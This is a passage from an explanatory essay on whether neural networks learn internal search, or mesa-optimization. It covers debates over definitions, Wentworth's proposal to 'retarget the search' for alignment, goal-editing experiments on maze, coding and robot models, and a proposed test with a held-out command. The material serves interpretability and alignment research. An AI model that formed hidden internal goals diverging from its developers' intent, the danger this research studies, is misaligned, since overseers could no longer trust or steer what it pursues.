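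The same essay suggests measuring search by how much it narrows the options, so that finding one solution among 2ᴺ candidates counts as N bits of optimization. Picking one number out of 1,000 then counts as about ten bits, however the model does it. Choosing the right branch of a two-branch star counts as one bit, whether the star has a depth of 3 or 20, so the measure doesn't reflect how long a chain the model needs to eliminate the wrong options.

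The Manhattan model is closer to control than to search. It uses two local rules to choose among possible turns, not complete routes, and it can't undo a turn. It can still recover from many detours because it applies the same rules from wherever it ends up.

Joining two remembered facts involves the least choice, at least in the standard account, where a single bridge entity connects them. The process would be more like selection if the model first recalls many related facts and then picks out the answer, as Liu and colleagues propose.

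### Two objections

A model that only follows local rules can still be searching, because every algorithm consists of simple steps. Breadth-first search looks at the neighbors of one node at a time, and a chess program runs on gates that each combine a few bits. If simple parts ruled out search, no computer program could search. This is also the strongest argument for the heuristics hypothesis.

The skeptics' best reply is to base their case on how the rules are combined. Breadth-first search and the tree model's fallback rule both use only local information, but only breadth-first search keeps track of the nodes it has yet to explore and checks whether it has reached the goal. Finding local rules inside a model is therefore not evidence for or against search.

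The opposite objection is that "search" means very little if it covers any computation that depends on a goal, since a table listing the right move for every graph and goal would qualify. One commenter on Vendrov's essay suggested that Wentworth's definition would include lookup tables and every other way of solving a problem.

Wentworth replied that general search excludes methods that work for only a few problems, which gives the term some meaning. For example, the small tree model could not have stored a table covering every tree, so its success shows that it has a compact method. That is a good reason to expect it to solve other trees of the same kind.

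The reply works only because the method is general, but Gauss-Jordan elimination is general too. Describing a model as weighing alternatives therefore requires a narrower term than "search". To avoid the confusion, Vendrov decided to switch to Demski's term "selection".

### Disagreements about facts and about words

Whether climbing a tree counts as search depends mostly on how search is defined. People who agree on what every attention head does can still disagree about the label, so more experiments on the model would not settle the question. Under Vendrov's definition, the climb is not very search-like, because it evaluates no alternatives. Someone else could call it an ideally efficient search, because it never visits a wrong branch. Under Wentworth's definition, people could argue about whether 16-node trees are a broad enough class of problems.

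Other disagreements are factual. Researchers could test whether a path-merging model only checks that a neighbor reaches the goal or also compares distances, and whether the facts a language model recalls early on compete to become its answer.

The largest factual disagreement is about what training tends to produce. Hubinger and colleagues' *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* suggests that a network trained to play chess well would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search. Vendrov doubts their argument that a preference for compact methods would lead training to produce search, because training adjusts a computation of fixed size, perhaps 50 sequential steps of 100 million multiplications and additions each, rather than selecting for the shortest program. On this view, any computation used for search is unavailable for a better set of direct rules.

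Vendrov makes an exception for problems with few regularities to exploit, such as random mazes, where training might favor search. The graph experiments partly support this, because models handled long lookaheads much better when the training graphs made shortcuts less useful. But removing shortcuts isn't always enough, since many models trained on star graphs learned no working strategy.

Evidence that a model searches would not by itself show that the model is dangerous. *Thoughts on Dangerous Learned Optimization*, an online essay, distinguishes optimizing for a goal in the outside world from running a search as part of a task, and describes only the first as dangerous. Its author isn't sure that the distinction is real. If it is, a model that finds a path through the graph in its prompt is doing the second, harmless kind, even under the broadest definition of search.

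## Changing the goal as a test of general search

A route-planning program can use the same method to find a route to Seattle or San Francisco, because the destination is an input. John Wentworth calls this property retargetability and regards it as a key feature of general search. If a model searches in this sense, replacing its goal should redirect everything else it does.

### Retarget the search

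In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022), Wentworth proposed using retargetability to make AI systems safer. Developers would find the model's internal concept of what they want it to pursue, such as the user's intentions. They would then find the model's search process and make that concept the goal of the search. The proposal assumes that the model has such a concept and that training has produced a general search. Wentworth accepts that either assumption could fail, and that people would still have to choose the right goal.

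A follow-up essay, *What's General-Purpose Search* (2022), gives a reason to expect retargetability. To plan a route from Los Angeles to Seattle, one can first plan a route to San Francisco, which is the same kind of problem with a different destination. A method that accepts any destination can solve both, so training that favors compact methods might favor it. Ivan Vendrov replied that this reuse strengthens the push toward search only in recurrent networks, which excludes ordinary transformers.

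Another objection is that an efficient search also needs heuristics, which may be specific to the goal. Wentworth replied in the comments on the original proposal that ignoring some of a problem's constraints often produces heuristics. For example, ignoring the walls of a maze gives the straight-line distance, which is a useful guide to any target. This distance still works as a guide if one cell is off limits, because a detour can only make the route longer. But it helps little in finding the longest route, so a method can work for every destination and still be tied to one kind of goal.

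### Three ways to change a goal

Researchers can test retargetability in three ways, each more demanding than the last:

- A prompt test gives the model a new goal of a familiar kind, such as a different goal node.
- A patching test makes the same change inside the model, by replacing the activations that represent the goal.
- A new-kind test asks for something that training never asked for, such as a route that avoids a certain node, or the longest route.

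The path-finding models described earlier routinely pass the prompt test, because every prompt includes the goal node. A model whose first move changes correctly with the goal can't be using only rules that ignore the goal. But it could have a separate rule for each goal, because every goal appeared in training. The tree model trained on 150,000 randomly labeled trees, so each of its 16 labels was the goal in about 9,400 of them.

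A model can also pass this test while something other than the goal influences its moves. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* describes a 20-billion-parameter model that moved around a grid about equally well after the researchers swapped its start and goal. The model always fetched a key when it needed one to open a door. When the researchers removed the door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves were toward the key.

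### Swapping goals in the tree model

*Interpreting Planning in Transformers* (Sheshadri, Levoso and colleagues, 2023) reports a patching test from a hackathon that preceded the tree study. The researchers gave a six-layer tree model two prompts with the same tree but different goals, copied activations from one run into the other, and measured the effect at the node where the two correct paths separate.

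Replacing the vector at the goal's position had a large effect before the first layer and little effect after it. By then, the first attention head had copied the goal to the positions where the model writes the path. Replacing the vector at the node where the paths separate also had a very large effect.

These results show where the model carries the goal information, but they add less to the prompt test than they seem to. Before the first layer, the vector at the goal's position contains only the goal token and its place in the prompt, so replacing it has the same effect as changing the goal in the prompt. In later layers, the vector at the current node also contains nodes that the backward climb has found, so replacing it can transfer part of the answer. The cleanest test would replace the current node's vector just after the first layer, when it contains the goal but the climb has not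 begun.

### A maze agent with an editable goal

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) edited a goal more directly. Their agent was a convolutional network, not a transformer, and processed images by applying small filters across the whole picture. It had learned by trial and error to reach a piece of cheese in a maze, and during training the cheese was always near the top right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the corner.

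About halfway through, the network has 128 grids of activations laid out like the maze. In 11 of them, high values marked the location of the cheese. Mini and colleagues replaced these 11 grids with ones from other mazes and recorded the agent's most likely move at the point where the routes to the cheese and the corner separate. The move changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the replacement grids came from a maze with the cheese in a different place, and in 11% when the cheese was in the same place.

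They could also redirect the agent by raising just one of the 32,768 activations at that stage. It then often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. To measure this, they took the agent's probability of making each move on the direct path to the target and computed

score = (p₁ · p₂ · … · pₙ)^(1/n)

where n is the number of moves. In 13×13 mazes, the average score was 0.647 when they edited one grid and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Moving the cheese itself worked better, so the network must have other ways of tracking it. Targets far from the route to the top right corner were harder to reach.

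The agent's goal is therefore partly separate from its method, but every edit still gave it a location to reach. The edits were also unusually simple because the activations are laid out like the maze. In a transformer, a researcher first has to find out how the model represents a location.

*Understanding mesa-optimization using toy models* (2023), a research plan by Ivanitskiy's team, listed changing the goal representation in maze-solving transformers as a long-term experiment. Spies and colleagues later reported interventions on such transformers, but these changed the connections in the maze, so they tested the model's map and not its goal.

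### Editing goals in transformers

Some stronger results come from larger transformers. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) studied a 32-billion-parameter coding model as it worked through a list of sub-tasks, such as checking whether any words are palindromes. They prepared two prompts that differed in the next sub-task, then made 250 attention heads read the task description from the other prompt. The model switched to the other prompt's sub-task about 94% of the time, even when the two prompts used different programming languages. It wrote the new sub-task in the language of its own prompt, which is good evidence that it represents the sub-task separately from the programming language.

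However, changing what these heads read from the task description is similar to changing the prompt, and all the sub-tasks were ordinary coding tasks. The model also writes its code over many forward passes. Sen Sharma and colleagues argue that it keeps rereading the task and comparing it with the code written so far, so the experiment doesn't show a search within a single pass.

In *Localizing and Editing the Goal Representation of a Vision-Language-Action Model*, Srivastava and Aqlan (2026) tested OpenVLA, a transformer that controls a robot arm from camera images and written instructions. Their version was fine-tuned on ten tasks in one simulated scene. They tried to make the robot do a different task from the one in its instruction.

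| Edit | Layer | Runs redirected |
|---|---|---|
| Add a fixed vector at the instruction tokens | 8 | 12 of 18 |
| Replace the last prompt token's vector once | 16 | 0 of 18 |
| Replace the vectors at every action token | 16 | 7 of 18 |
| Replace the vectors at every action token | 24 | 15 of 18 |

The timing matters because the model writes each robot movement as several tokens. By layer 16, the first token depends mostly on the last prompt token, so replacing the last prompt token's vector almost completely changes the first part of the movement. The other parts barely change, because their tokens can still attend to the original instruction.

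This may explain a weaker result in *STAGE* (2026), which also patched OpenVLA at layer 16. Across 100 examples with a different target, the patch moved the action toward the new target's action only 37% of the time, although a probe could read the target from the activations. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026), editing one layer made several other robot models pursue a chosen task when the instruction was meaningless filler. The edits came from runs with the real instruction in the same scene, so they restored goals that the models could already pursue. They didn't have to override a competing instruction.

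Srivastava and Aqlan also ran a test that came close to giving the robot a new kind of goal. They told it not to do one of the ten tasks, and it did the forbidden task in 79% of runs, about as often as it completed tasks it was told to do (78%). None of the fine-tuning instructions contained a negation. A linear classifier could detect the word "not" perfectly at layer 4, so the information was present but had no detectable effect on which task the robot did. The model could thus be redirected between familiar tasks but did not follow a prohibition. The evidence comes from one scene, and most of the edits were tested on only 18 runs each.

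A smaller agent showed even less sign of a separate goal. *Can We Change the Goals of a Toy RL Agent?* (2025) describes a 5-million-parameter transformer trained to play Craftax, a game similar to Minecraft. Probes predicted the agent's next achievement no better from its activations than from its raw input, and editing the activations didn't redirect the agent. The researcher then trained copies of the agent on single goals, such as hunting cows, and transferred the most-changed weights into the original agent. Transferring between 500 and 50,000 weights was enough for it to match the copies. The researcher interpreted the results to mean that the agent has reflexes for particular goals, not long-range reasoning that can be directed at any goal.

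### A goal that is not a leaf

The tree model's known mechanism lets us predict how the model would handle an unfamiliar kind of goal. Brinkmann and colleagues trained it only on goals that are leaves, and its fallback rule lowers the scores of leaves and raises those of nodes with children. Given a goal that has children, the model should still find the right route but may not stop when it reaches the goal.

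Suppose the goal in the earlier tree with the path A→B→C→D→E→F→G→H is D instead of H. The labels are random, so the token for D was often the goal in training, and only the goal's position in the tree is new. Exactly one edge ends at D, so the backward climb can start there. Layer 2 finds C, layer 3 finds B and layer 4 finds the root, A. The model should therefore choose B over the root's other child, I.

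The fallback rule should help too. Once the model has written C, the heads in layers 5 and 6 attend to the edge D→E but not C→D, which raises D's score. A leaf goal gets no such increase. Every node on the path to D, including D, has children, so avoiding leaves is never a mistake on this path.

If the model goes wrong, it will probably do so after reaching D. In training, every path ended at a leaf, where the model could go no further. If it keeps writing after D, the fallback rule favors E, so it may overshoot the goal. This is a prediction, not an experimental result, and it is less certain than the prediction about the route because the published mechanism doesn't cover how the model learns to stop. If the model often took the wrong branch on the way to nearby goals like D, the account of the climb would be incomplete.

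Even if the model passed, it would only have found a route to a node, as in training. Trees are also unsuitable for the tests suggested above that use a new kind of goal. A tree has only one route to the goal, so the longest route is also the shortest, and avoiding a node on that route makes the goal unreachable.

### When a search can't use a new goal

A graph with several routes shows why failing a test with a new kind of goal doesn't rule out search. Suppose the edges are A→B, A→C, B→X, C→X, X→G, C→D, D→E and E→G, and the model has to get from A to G. Either B or C is a valid first move. If the model has to avoid X or take the longest route, only C works.

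Suppose the model uses the forward version of path merging. Its set of reachable nodes is B, X and G for node B, and C, D, E, X and G for node C. Both sets contain X and G, so they don't show that only C has a route around X. They also don't record route lengths. The model would therefore lack the information it needs for either new goal, even if it processed the request correctly. Someone could make it avoid X by deleting X's edges from the prompt, but that would turn the new kind of goal into a familiar one.

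A commenter on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* made a related point about Stockfish, a chess program that undoubtedly searches. If its goal were to have as many pawns as possible, it could still examine sequences of moves, but its rules for judging positions and its tables of solved endgames would no longer help because they are designed for winning.

Success can also be misleading, because a collection of separate rules can avoid nodes and take long routes if training covered both. A good test therefore needs a goal that is new to the model but expressed in terms that appeared in training.

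### A test with a held-out combination

In one such test, researchers would train a model on directed acyclic graphs with three commands: take the shortest route, take the longest route, and take the shortest route that avoids a given node. They would leave out the fourth combination, the longest route that avoids a given node. They could then test the model on graphs where each of the four commands has a different correct first move. In the example below, the start has four children, and the routes through the first two pass through X.

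| Command | In training? | Correct child | Edges in the route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | Yes | 1 | 3 |
| Longest | Yes | 2 | 7 |
| Shortest, avoiding X | Yes | 3 | 4 |
| Longest, avoiding X | No | 4 | 6 |

A model whose method works for any combination of these requirements should choose child 4. A model with a separate set of rules for each command has no rules for the new combination, so it would probably use the rules for a familiar command. Choosing child 2 would suggest that it ignored the node to avoid, and choosing child 3 that it ignored the request for a long route.

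The researchers should also train a second model on all four commands. If that model succeeds, a lack of layers can't explain the first model's failure. A patching test could then copy the representation of "avoid X" from a prompt that asks for the shortest route into one that asks for the longest. If the model keeps this requirement separate from the rest of its method, its choice should change from child 2 to child 4.

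A model could still pass this version by combining the votes of two heuristics, one that penalizes children leading to X and one that favors children with long routes. Some test graphs should therefore give child 4 a short side route through X as well. The first heuristic would then penalize every child with a long route, and the model would have to detect that child 4 has another route to the goal.
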